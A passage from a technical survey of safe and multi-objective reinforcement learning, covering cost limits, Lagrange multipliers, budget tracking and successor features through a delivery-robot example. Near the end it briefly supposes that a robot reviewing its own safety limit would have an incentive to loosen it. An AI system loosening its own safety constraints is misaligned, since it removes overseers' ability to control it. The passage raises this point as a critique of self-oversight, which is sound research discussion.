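These counts are less reassuring for strict limits, because each result is an average over three limits, such as 10, 20 and 40. A robot that had a cost of 15 whatever the limit would use 150, 75 and 37.5 per cent of those limits. Its average would be 87.5 per cent, which counts as a success even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50 per cent. RCDT averaged 98 or 99 per cent of the limits on five of its 29 successful tasks.

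PLS, proposed by Wachi and colleagues, trains a constrained decision transformer on recorded data, then searches for the target reward and target cost that yield the most reward while keeping the actual cost within the limit. This adjusts the targets without changing the trained network. If a target of 25 unsafe steps produces 35, for example, the operator can set a lower target.

The search runs on the real robot, so it has to avoid unsafe trials. It begins with one pair known to be safe, probably a modest reward with a very low cost. After each trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the reward and cost of untried pairs, with a margin of error for each prediction. PLS tries a new pair only if even a pessimistic prediction of its cost is within the limit. It first explores to enlarge the set of pairs that meet this test, then looks for the highest reward among them.

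Under the paper's assumptions, every pair that PLS tries has an expected cost within the limit, with a probability the operator chooses in advance. The assumptions include the safe starting pair, a known bound on how quickly the cost changes with the targets, and a Gaussian process that describes the robot correctly. Wachi and colleagues admit that building an accurate model isn't always feasible and that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

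In the main test, with a limit of 20, PLS met the limit on all nine tasks, while the constrained decision transformer with the usual requests exceeded it on two. On Ant-Circle, searching for better requests reduced the cost from 223 to 77 per cent of the limit, while the normalised reward fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. The search also corrected excessive caution on a hopping robot's task, where the transformer used 12 per cent of the permitted cost with the usual request and 42 per cent with PLS, which raised the reward from 0.68 to 0.83. However, a limit of 20 isn't especially strict, so these results don't show how PLS would do at a limit of 5.

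A new limit requires a new search, which takes trial episodes but no training. The earlier trials remain useful because the results of a pair of requests don't depend on the limit. If the city tightens the limit, though, the operator needs a starting pair that is safe under the new one.

### Switching between a bold policy and a careful one

*Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) presents CAPS, a method that uses no requests. CAPS learns two policies from recorded data, one that maximises reward regardless of cost and one that minimises cost regardless of reward. The two policies share most of one network. CAPS also learns to estimate future reward and cost.

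CAPS uses the limit only at deployment. At each step, both policies propose an action. CAPS rules out any action whose estimated future cost, added to the cost so far, would exceed the limit, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated cost. The future-cost estimate assumes that the robot will be as careful as possible afterwards, so the riskier action passes as long as that care is expected to keep the total cost within the limit.

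With a perfect cost estimate, the expected total cost over T steps is at most

max(d, lowest achievable cost) + Tε

where ε measures how much luck matters. It is the largest difference that chance can make, in one step, to the lowest future cost still achievable. If everything is predictable, ε is zero and CAPS meets any feasible limit. On a street, a pedestrian's sudden step may matter a lot. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, the second term is 100, which makes the guarantee useless for a limit of 25.

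Chemingui and colleagues tested two versions of CAPS, built on different training algorithms, on 38 tasks. When results were averaged over three limits, the better version met the requirement on 34 tasks and the constrained decision transformer met it on 19. They also tested each level of strictness separately. The first number in each row is the limit for most of the driving and running tasks, and the second is the limit for the tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium suite.

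| Limits | CAPS, first version | CAPS, second version | Constrained decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 10 or 20 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 15 or 30 | 31 | 29 | 19 |
| 20 or 40 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 30 or 60 | 33 | 34 | 22 |
| 40 or 80 | 33 | 35 | 25 |

At the strictest setting, even the better version failed on more than half of the tasks. Chemingui and colleagues call this reasonable because the benchmark's designers had higher limits in mind. That defense is of little help to an operator in a city that has just had an accident, who will want a setting this strict.

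CAPS also earned less reward on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the first version's average normalised reward was 0.36, against 0.54 for the constrained decision transformer, which often broke the limit to earn it. Adding policies with intermediate goals helped a little up to four policies, but eight were hardly better. The quality of the cost estimates mattered more. When each policy had its own estimates instead, CAPS often classified both proposals as too dangerous and became overly cautious.

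### What the setting doesn't guarantee

A robot may accept any number as its limit, including one it can't obey. If the operator enters a limit looser than any tested, the program can use the loosest tested one, because a robot that stays within 60 also stays within 70. This doesn't work for a limit stricter than any tested, because staying within 20 doesn't show that the robot can stay within 10. The operator may then have to switch to a separate cautious policy or park the robot.

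When a policy has several limits, it can face a new combination of them even if it has trained on each value separately. A robot's training might include runs with few collisions and late deliveries, and runs with more collisions and prompt deliveries, but none with few collisions and prompt deliveries. In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated drone with separate limits on collisions, high speed and low speed. A constrained decision transformer broke its limits under combinations outside the training range, and violations by the methods they compared grew as the combinations moved further from that range.

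Their own method uses a separate network for each limit to predict how much reward is achievable under it, then combines the predictions into one target reward. In a test on only one task, it kept all three costs within their limits even for the most distant combinations of limits tested. In a comparison on ten tasks with two or three limits each, it met every limit on all ten tasks, while CAPS did so on seven and the constrained decision transformer on one.

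None of these settings guarantees that a single episode will stay under the threshold. CCPO, RCDT, PLS and CAPS all aim to control expected cost, and the experiments average over many episodes, so the robot that got jammed against the shop window would still pass at a setting of 25. The constrained decision transformer and CAPS do track cost during an episode, but the transformer's output can fail to follow the target as it falls, and both of the actions CAPS chooses between can exceed the cost still allowed.

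Equal increases in the threshold do not always change behaviour by similar amounts. Yao and colleagues found that CCPO responded smoothly, but plots from Wachi and colleagues show that other policies can be far too risky at one threshold and too cautious at another. Sometimes the best behaviour changes abruptly. If the delivery robot has to use one driving style for each limit, it should drive moderately at limits from 20 up to 50 and switch to the fast style only at 50. A network that smooths over this change might speed up at a limit of 40 and exceed it.

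An operator therefore has to measure the actual cost at each setting people may use, and at points in between. The collision test that takes 299 clean episodes at one setting would take 3,887 at 13 settings, from 10 to 70 in steps of five. Offering only a few tested settings requires less testing, and a city that wants 27 can use the setting for 25.

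## Policies that track their remaining safety budget

A threshold-conditioned policy such as CCPO receives the same limit throughout an episode, whether the robot has had no unsafe steps so far or 20. Two other groups of methods give the policy a number that changes as costs occur. In one group, the number is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the agent is missing its requirement. In the other, it is the remaining cost budget.

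### A multiplier that keeps changing after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy that takes both the state and the multiplier λ as inputs. The training program samples many values of λ, and a standard algorithm learns the best behaviour for each. During training, λ doesn't respond to what the agent does. Once the agent is in operation, a program updates λ after every short period:

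λ ← max(0, λ + η × (required level − actual level))

For a cost limit, the bracketed term is the actual cost minus the limit. This is the update used in Lagrangian training, but it now runs on the deployed agent and selects among behaviours the policy has already learned.

In their patrol problem, no fixed weights reliably make the agent divide its time equally between its base and the two regions, but changing multipliers can. The agent shuttles between the base and the region with the higher multiplier while both are below 1, and stays in that region once its multiplier exceeds 1. With η = 0.3, the multipliers can go through this cycle:

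| Period | λ for region 1 | λ for region 2 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Shuttle between base and region 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.02 | Stay in region 2 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.82 | Stay in region 1 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.92 | Shuttle between base and region 2 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Shuttle between base and region 1 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.97 | Shuttle between base and region 2 |

After period 6, the multipliers return to their starting values. The agent shuttles in four of the six periods, so it spends a third of its time at the base and a third in each region, ignoring the occasional step needed to cross between regions. No single period has the right mix, so the agent needs some memory of where it has been. The multipliers provide it, because each one grows with the time the agent still has to spend in a region.

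Ordinary Lagrangian training also switches between behaviours, but has to relearn each one. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran it on the patrol problem, the policy changed about 8,000 updates after the multiplier passed 1, whereas their own policy changed immediately.

### What the guarantee covers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run average meets every requirement with probability one, and that its expected reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best achievable, where B is the most a single step can differ from the required level. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that each period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run behaviour, and that the policy is optimal for every λ.

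The probability-one guarantee applies to the average over unlimited time, so it doesn't limit the shortfall on any particular day. If λ starts at 0, the update keeps the average shortfall after K updates to at most λ/(ηK), where λ is the current value. In the patrol example, λ stays below about 1.1, so after 100 updates each region's share is at most 4 percentage points short of a third. A larger η makes the agent catch up faster but weakens the guarantee on reward.

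In a harder test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a continuous space. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. The agent had no other task, so the test doesn't show how much the method reduces reward.

### Changing the threshold during operation

The threshold appears in the training reward only as a constant that is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which behaviour is best for a given λ. It affects only the update that runs during operation. An operator can therefore change it at any time without retraining, as long as the new limit is feasible and the multipliers it needs are within the trained range.

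When an operator changes the limit, the robot's behaviour takes time to adjust. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 25, λ is just above 0.5, and λ changes after every episode with η = 0.008. If the city lowers the limit to 10, the robot keeps driving moderately until λ passes 1.33. Each episode has 10 unsafe steps too many and raises λ by 0.08, so this takes 11 episodes and 110 excess unsafe steps. Their effect on the long-run average eventually becomes negligible, but the robot has still hit the pedestrians. An operator who knows from earlier runs that λ settles near 1.33 at this limit could set it to that value immediately.

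In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) tested several limits in a simulated electricity grid. Buildings with solar panels and batteries had to keep their combined average grid use below a limit while eventually meeting all their own demand. Each building had its own copy of the multiplier for the shared limit and averaged it with its neighbours' copies. The researchers trained only two policies, one for buildings with normal demand and one for buildings with double that demand.

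With limits of 30, 40 and 50 per cent of peak demand, the backlog of postponed demand stabilised. At 20 per cent it kept growing, because the buildings couldn't meet both requirements. The policies didn't reject the 20 per cent limit, so an operator has to watch for warning signs such as a growing backlog or a multiplier stuck at the top of its trained range. When the researchers turned off the averaging between neighbours, the multipliers of two high-demand buildings rose to the maximum of 15 and stayed there.

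For comparison, they trained 414 policies with fixed pairs of multipliers, and only 7 met a 27 per cent limit without a growing backlog. They also bound the excess, allowing for imperfect policies. The error in each building's policy adds to the bound, so a thousand small errors could add up to a large excess.

### Putting the unspent budget in the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, limit the total cost of each episode. They add one number, z, to the state. It starts at the budget d and changes after every step:

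z ← (z − cost)/γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the current step. In the experiments, γ is 1 for safety costs, so z is the budget minus the costs so far. The agent receives its normal reward while z is zero or more. Once z is negative, it receives a fixed penalty of n at every step instead.

For example, a delivery robot with a budget of 2 and a charge of 10 might have this episode:

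| Step | Unspent budget | Event | Cost | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Delivers a parcel | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | Brushes a bicycle | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Delivers a parcel | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Touches a wall | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Delivers a parcel | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | Clips a café chair | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | Delivers a parcel | 0 | −10 |

Each episode has its own budget, so a safer episode can't make up for one that exceeds it, although it could under a limit on the average. Costs are never negative, so the robot can't regain any of the budget during an episode either. If the penalty for exceeding the budget were infinite, any policy with a chance of exceeding it would have an expected total of minus infinity, so any policy that never exceeded it would be better. Tracking the remaining budget in effect turns a non-zero budget into a rule against ever entering certain states, which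 is the case where Massiani and colleagues found that large penalties work.

The policy needs to see the remaining budget, z, to use it well. A robot with 10 unsafe steps left might reasonably cut through a crowded arcade that it should avoid with none left. A policy that ignores past costs therefore generally can't be optimal when the cost limit applies to every episode, as Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*.

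The guarantee holds only if some policy never overspends, which may be impossible on a busy pavement. It also assumes an infinite charge, whereas any charge used in practice is finite. Suppose a shortcut gains one parcel but has a 0.1 per cent chance of overspending with 50 steps to go. At a charge of 10 per step, the expected loss is only 0.5, so the robot takes the shortcut. At 100 per step, the expected loss is 5 and it doesn't. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values converge to those under an infinite charge as n, the charge per step, grows. In their tests, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with very high costs, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000, which they attribute to numerical problems.

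The fixed charge also gives the agent no reason to avoid further collisions once the budget is gone, because the agent then loses n at every step whatever it does. An operator should switch to a separate cautious policy when the budget runs out.

### Tests with budgets not used in training

The budget is the starting value of z, so an operator can choose a new one at the start of any episode. Sootla and colleagues tested this on a simulated double pendulum. Policies trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, though a few episodes exceeded the limit. A budget of 40 is easier because the policy often had 40 left partway through a training episode, but it never had 80. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 stayed within the limit more reliably.

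These results come from five random seeds with 100 test episodes each, on a task much simpler than driving. In a Safety Gym navigation task with one fixed budget, a few episodes still exceeded the limit, and in a few others the agent stayed safe but did the task badly. Lagrangian methods scored better on the task on average but regularly exceeded the limit.

Two experiments tested what each part of the method contributes. Without the charge, agents behaved much like ones trained with no safety limit. Without z in the state, agents on the double pendulum left much of their budget unspent and did worse at the task. On a single pendulum, removing z made little difference, because every episode started from nearly the same position and used up the budget in much the same way. Testing only on the single pendulum could therefore wrongly suggest that the policy doesn't need z.

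Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that *Sauté RL* doesn't prevent violations during training. A successor, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), varies the budget on a schedule during training.

### Charging only the episodes that overspend

Jiang and colleagues also track the cost so far, but their penalty depends on how far the agent exceeds the limit. There is no penalty for an episode that stays within the limit, and for one that exceeds it, the penalty is λ times the episode's total cost. Further collisions past the limit therefore increase the penalty, unlike in *Sauté RL*.

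With a large enough λ, this also limits the chance of exceeding the budget. Suppose the delivery robot could earn 95 per episode with no limit and 60 if it never exceeded 25 unsafe steps. It can then gain at most 35 on average by exceeding the budget. If it does so with probability p, it loses at least 25λp on average, so p can't be above 35/(25λ). With λ = 140, that is 1 per cent. A different charge gives a different kind of limit; charging for only the excess, for example, corresponds to a limit on the expected excess. But the designer doesn't know beforehand exactly what limit a given λ will produce, so the problem of choosing a coefficient returns.

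A later version, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, compares three methods for choosing between routes. Two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. The Lagrangian method and the new method must each take every route at least 10 per cent of the time, to keep some randomness. The Lagrangian method favours the third route once λ exceeds 2.5, and the new method does so once λ exceeds 1. Both then earn 4 on average. *Sauté RL* always takes the third route and earns 3, which Jiang and colleagues consider too conservative.

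The example supports their claim that a smaller λ is enough, but the extra reward comes from the forced randomness, which they didn't impose on the *Sauté RL* method. Without that randomness, all three methods would take the third route every time at a large enough λ. The Lagrangian method and the new one also exceed a cost of 4 in a fifth of episodes. If the limit applies only to the average, the best policy takes the third route half the time and earns 5.5, but neither penalty favors it over every other policy.

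### When luck uses up the budget

A budget can also help enforce a limit on the average, but subtracting each cost isn't enough if the surroundings are unpredictable. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, rule out actions whose lowest expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 25 unsafe steps and can turn onto a street that is quiet half the time and crowded the other half. Even with the most careful driving, it will have 10 unsafe steps if the street is quiet and 30 if it is crowded. The average is 20, so the rule allows the turn. But the robot may then use all 25 if the street is quiet, and it needs 30 if the street is crowded, so its average can reach 27.5, which is above the limit.

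Their solution is to carry forward the slack, the difference between the budget and the lowest expected cost:

new budget = lowest expected cost from the new state + slack/γ

The slack here is 5. Without discounting, the new budget is 15 in the quiet street and 35 in the crowded one, so the average can't exceed 25. However, a single unlucky episode can now go well over 25, which *Sauté RL* is designed to prevent.

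Brahmanage and Kumar train on recorded data with randomly drawn budgets, so one policy can serve many limits. Averaged over three limits, the policy used 57, 67 and 81 per cent of its budget in three groups of simulated tasks. It earned about as much reward as CAPS in the first two groups and much more in the third, a set of driving tasks. When tested on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, it completed 88 per cent of voyages, compared with 73 per cent for CAPS, but came too close to other ships slightly more often.

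*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action before the agent takes it. A separate program uses the remaining budget, the time left and the current context to calculate how much cost the next action may incur. It then changes any proposed action that would exceed this limit.

In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) combine the two approaches. Their state includes the total violation so far, and the penalty for another unit of violation rises with that total, up to a maximum. If the maximum is 20 and applies from a total of 100 upwards, the penalty for another unit is about 10 when the total is 50. This works like a multiplier, but the agent can plan for how its actions will change the penalty. They prove that over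 T steps, total violation and total lost reward each grow at most roughly in proportion to √T, so the bound on average violation per step halves when the run is four times as long. The proof covers problems with finitely many states, where the agent knows the reward and cost functions in advance.

### Changing limits and faulty cost reports

The multiplier method and the budget method of *Sauté RL* differ in what they store and in how they respond to changes:

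| | Multiplier | Unspent budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stored number | The current price of cost, based on past violations | The cost still allowed in this episode |
| Scope of the limit | Long-run average | Each episode |
| Response to a tighter limit | λ climbs over several updates | The budget can drop immediately |
| Effect of an accidental reset | λ has to climb again from 0 | The robot gets a full new budget |

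The operator can change a budget during an episode by adding the new limit minus the old one to z. If the limit falls from 25 to 10 after 8 unsafe steps, z drops from 17 to 2, and a policy trained with small budgets should become cautious at once. If the same change comes after 12 unsafe steps, z becomes −2 and the operator needs the fallback policy. Sootla and colleagues set their budgets at the start of each episode, so their tests don't cover mid-episode changes. The policy may also face unfamiliar combinations, such as a budget of 2 with nearly the whole episode left.

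If collision reports arrive three episodes late, λ keeps rising for three episodes after the robot has become careful enough, and keeps falling for three after it has become too careless. The swings get wider, but the long-run average can still meet the limit if every report eventually arrives. With a budget, a report can arrive too late to stop the robot from exceeding it. A robot that appears to have 2 unsafe steps left, but has taken 3 that haven't been reported, is already over its limit.

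Missing reports are worse, because neither method can correct for them. If the robot's bumper misses one contact in five, the multiplier holds the recorded average at 25, but the true average is about 31. A robot that uses up a recorded budget of 25 also takes about 31 real unsafe steps on average.

False alarms have the opposite effect. With 20 false alarms per episode and a limit of 25, the robot can take only 5 real unsafe steps without exceeding it. With 30, no behaviour can meet the limit, so λ rises to the top of its trained range and the robot becomes as cautious as its training allows. Under *Sauté RL*, the budget runs out before the end of a typical episode, and from then on the robot has no incentive to avoid real collisions.

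## Changing goals and priorities without retraining

A delivery company might start carrying hot meals as well as parcels, or decide that saving battery charge matters more than speed, while the city's safety limit for its robot stays the same. If a single reward combines all the robot's goals, engineers would have to write a new one and retrain the robot. They can avoid some of that work if the robot learns about each goal separately, before anyone decides how much each goal matters.

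### Keeping the rewards apart

In *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one per objective. The robot might get (1, 0) for delivering a parcel and (0, 1) for delivering a meal. The agent's value estimates are also lists, with one predicted total per objective. To choose between actions, it needs a rule for comparing these lists, usually a weighted sum such as 0.7 × parcels + 0.3 × meals.

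If the company knows its weights and will keep them, one policy trained for those weights is enough. But the weights may be unknown during training or change later, as Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. For these cases, *multi-policy* methods train a set of policies for different priorities, and the company picks one when it knows what it wants. A *convex coverage set* includes a best policy for every possible weighting.

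Such a set can leave out good policies. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) uses a small grid world in which a submarine searches for treasure and has to trade the treasure's value against the time taken to reach it. Ten non-random policies lie on the Pareto front, but only four can be best under a weighted sum. The other six lie in concave parts of the front, which weighted sums miss just as fixed penalties do.

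### One policy that takes the weights as input

A single network can replace the set if it receives the weights along with the state. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one by copying each recorded step several times, each time with different weights and a recalculated reward. For example, a step that takes one unit of time and half a unit of fuel scores −0.9 if the weights are 0.8 for time and 0.2 for fuel, and −0.75 if the weights are equal. The agent learns about many priorities from the same experience.

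They tested this on a particle that had to reach a point on a line while saving time and fuel. As the weight on time rose, the agent used more fuel and less time, as it should. It came close to the best possible result but didn't find the best technique. To save fuel, the particle should accelerate hard, coast and brake hard, but the agent learned to accelerate gently. When all the weight was on fuel, the best policy was to stay still, but the agent crept forward, using fuel without ever reaching the point.

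Like penalty coefficients, weights depend on the scale of each reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the example of a vacuuming robot that measures square feet cleaned and kilowatt-hours used. In their method, the designer instead sets how far each objective may shift the policy's action probabilities at each update. An objective with a larger allowance has more influence, and multiplying its reward by 100 has no effect. But the company still can't tell from an allowance how many meals it will get. The allowances also stay fixed during a training run, so covering several priorities takes several runs.

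### Predicting how an old policy would do at a new task

*Successor features* let an agent work out how well an old policy would serve a new goal without running it again. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward for each step as features times weights:

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w

The features φ record what happened, such as one parcel delivered and no meals. The weights w say how much each of those things is worth. For each stored policy, the agent learns the expected future total of every feature if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy:

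ψ(s, a) = E[φ_0 + γφ_1 + γ²φ_2 + …]

These totals are the successor features. They don't depend on the weights, so when the weights change, the agent gets the policy's new value by multiplication:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The agent then combines its stored policies. At each step, it calculates this value for every available action under every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value. The policy that gives the highest value may change from one state to the next. Barreto and colleagues call this method *generalised policy improvement*.

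Suppose the delivery robot has stored one policy trained only on parcels and another trained only on meals. It is equally likely to start at the market or the station, and only its first choice matters. The company now decides that a parcel and a meal are each worth 1.

| Start | Stored policy | Parcels | Meals | Unsafe steps | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Parcels | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
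| Market | Meals | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Station | Parcels | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Station | Meals | 4 | 5 | 40 | 9 |

The robot follows the parcels policy from the market and the meals policy from the station. It makes 9.5 deliveries on average, compared with 8 if it always used the parcels policy and 9 if it always used the meals policy. It needs no training to combine the policies this way.

In the safety column, each stored policy averages 22.5 unsafe steps, within the city's limit of 25, but the combination averages 40. This happens because the robot chooses policies only by the weighted total, which gives unsafe steps no weight. If the company gave each unsafe step a weight of −0.05, the robot would use the meals policy from both places and comply with the limit. With a weight of −0.01, it would still average 40. So the company has to find a penalty coefficient again, although here it can test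 each candidate with arithmetic instead of a training run.

### How much the combination can lose

If the value estimates are exact, the combined policy does at least as well under the new weights as every stored policy, from every state. Barreto and colleagues also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights. If each stored policy was optimal for the weights it was trained on, the loss is at most

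2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × D + ε)

D is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights with a stored policy, φ_max is the largest size of the feature list at any step, and ε is the largest error in the value estimates. The bound expresses the idea that an agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one.

The bound is often loose. With γ = 0.99, φ_max = 1 and exact estimates, it allows a loss of up to 20 at a distance of 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches 0.5.

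The method did much better in tests than the bound guarantees. In one test, an agent collected objects in four connected rooms over 250 tasks, and the value of each type of object changed with each new task, every 20,000 steps. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an earlier method for reusing policies. That earlier method earned about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that isn't designed to reuse policies.

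### Deciding which policies to store

In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) show that learning successor features is the same problem as learning with several objectives, with each feature treated as an objective. They prove that if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, the combined policy is optimal for every weighting of the objectives.

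Their algorithm builds such a set by first training one policy for each objective alone. It then looks for *corner weights*, where the best stored policy changes, because the stored policies are furthest from optimal at one of these corners. For the delivery robot, the parcels and meals policies tie when parcels have 57 per cent of the weight, so the next training run would use those weights. The algorithm stops when no new policy could do better than the stored ones at any corner.

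Combining a few stored policies can produce many others. On another version of the submarine task, three stored policies were enough to recover the whole convex coverage set. In a test with a simulated arm, the goal changed every 10,000 steps to one the agent hadn't seen. The combined policy always earned about as much reward as the alternatives or more, while an ordinary agent that had to keep relearning struggled. The comparison doesn't count the 15 earlier rounds of training that produced the stored policies.

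The number of policies needed rises steeply with the number of objectives. A company that wanted a separate policy for every weighting in steps of 10 per cent would need 11 policies for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Corner weights and combination reduce these numbers, but Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that a complete set often contains many policies.

### Meeting one threshold before pursuing the next goal

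In a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on any other, which may not be what the company wants. *Thresholded lexicographic ordering* instead ranks the objectives and gives each one except the last a threshold. The agent first compares actions on the top objective, treating any value above the threshold as equal to the threshold. If several actions tie for best, it compares those on the second objective in the same way, and so on.

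When safety comes first and the threshold is 25 unsafe steps, the cautious and moderate driving styles tie on safety, and the robot picks the moderate one because it delivers more. If the threshold is 4, no style meets it, so the robot picks the cautious one, which comes closest. Skalse and Abate used this kind of ranking as an example of a task that no single reward can express.

Without thresholds, the ordering would become a strict priority, so the robot would always drive cautiously. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give algorithms for this strict ordering, prove that they converge to the right policies, and apply them to safety constraints.

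A company can change its priorities by reordering the objectives or moving a threshold, but the robot may then need to relearn its value estimates. The estimated value of turning into a street includes the value of the robot's later actions, which depend on the old order. Thresholds in these methods also often apply to the total from each state onward, not to the total for the whole episode. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that its version suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections in the policy.

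### Low-impact agents

A safety measure that isn't defined in terms of the task can stay in place when the task changes. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, tested agents with two objectives, completing a main task and keeping their impact on their surroundings small. The program calculated impact directly from the state of the environment, so nobody had to list the possible side effects.

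The impact measure is *potential-based*, which means that each state has a number and the agent's impact reward at each step is the change in that number. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the last state's number minus the first state's. So a robot that moves a chair to get past and then puts it back loses no impact reward overall, and it can't gain extra by moving the chair back and forth.

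Vamplew, Foale and colleagues compared agents using several lexicographic rules with an ordinary agent that had one reward. The reward in each test deliberately left something out, so they judged every agent by a separate measure of the behaviour they wanted. Agents using thresholded rules could find policies that balanced the task and its impact. But agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, and the researchers found that noisy value estimates interfere with such rules.

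### Why small errors matter more with thresholds

Some errors come from how agents learn several values at once. *gTLO* (2022) describes a common update that estimates the value of each objective as if all later actions will serve that objective alone. The robot's safety estimate is then based on very careful driving, and its delivery estimate on very fast driving. The robot can't drive both ways at once, so the estimates are too optimistic.

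Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested how such optimism affects different decision rules. They gave an agent the true values of the ten submarine policies, added the same error to all of them, and recorded which policy looked best. They repeated this 1,000 times with random weights or thresholds for each rule. The error did not change the choices made with weighted sums, because it raised every score equally. Under a thresholded rule, even a tiny error caused many wrong choices, and with large errors almost every choice was wrong.

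In one case, the submarine had a limit of 13 time steps. A policy that took 14 steps to fetch a valuable treasure broke the limit and ranked eighth of the ten. When its time was underestimated by one step, it appeared to comply and ranked first. For a safety limit, underestimating is worse than overestimating because it can lead the agent to pick a policy that breaks the limit. Engineers have to guess how much to tighten the limit to compensate, because real errors vary between policies and can't be cancelled by a single known adjustment.

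Exact learning doesn't remove the problem entirely. In another of Vamplew and colleagues' examples, an agent had two ways to continue from one state, which both scored 9 but gave different amounts of each objective. It switched between them at random, so its estimate for reaching that state was the average of the two sets of amounts, which scored only 5. It therefore chose an alternative that scored 7. Breaking ties the same way every time prevented this mistake in almost 30 per cent of all trials, but didn't eliminate it. Weighted sums don't have this problem, because averaging two sets of amounts with equal scores gives the same score.

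### The review-and-adjust cycle

In their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle for managing such systems after deployment. The system first learns a set of policies for different priorities. Someone selects the policy that best fits current priorities, the system carries it out, and an overseer reviews the results. Reviews can follow an incident or happen at regular intervals. What happens next depends on what the overseer finds:

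| Finding | Response | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| People want a different balance | Select another stored policy | Meals now matter more than parcels |
| Value estimates are wrong or very uncertain | Train further with the same objectives | The robot misjudges braking on steep streets |
| An objective is missing | Add it and change the system itself | Residents complain about noise |

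A tighter safety limit can require one of three responses. If a stored policy already meets the new limit, the operator only has to select it. If none does, the robot needs more training. If the limit concerns something the robot has never measured, engineers have to add a new objective.

The separate values also help in reviewing a collision. Engineers can see the predicted number of deliveries and unsafe steps for each option, and what the robot would have done under other weights. With a single reward, they can see only that the chosen action had the highest score.

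Vamplew and colleagues propose the cycle but don't test it. They would also let the system oversee itself. That may be reasonable for choosing between parcels and meals, but a robot that reviews its own safety limit has an incentive to loosen it.

### How immediate the adaptation is

Vamplew and colleagues write that an agent with several rewards can adapt quickly or even immediately when its goals change. This is true of the first row of the table, but it depends on what the agent recorded and which states it has visited.

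Adapting immediately to a new goal can require a lot of preparation. Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and it got better at reaching the other 8 as well. But the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had tracked the "new" goals from the start. A robot that had never recorded noise could not switch to quiet driving in the same way.

Stored policies can still be useful when a feature is missing. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features can't express exactly. For example, if a robot has recorded its speed, speed may be a fair substitute for noise. The guarantee weakens as the substitute gets worse. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in the reward at each step can change a policy's estimated total reward by as much as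 10.

New weights also can't make up for missing experience, such as when the parcels policy never went near the restaurants. Barreto and colleagues also assume that only the reward changes. After a heavy snowfall, the robot slides further when it brakes, so the stored totals for parcels, meals and collisions may all be wrong.

### New priorities under a fixed safety limit

An agent that explores widely enough to prepare for any goal may collide many times while exploring. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm that explores once, within the safety limits and without knowing the company's priorities. It can then use the recorded data to calculate a safe policy for any priorities, without further driving.

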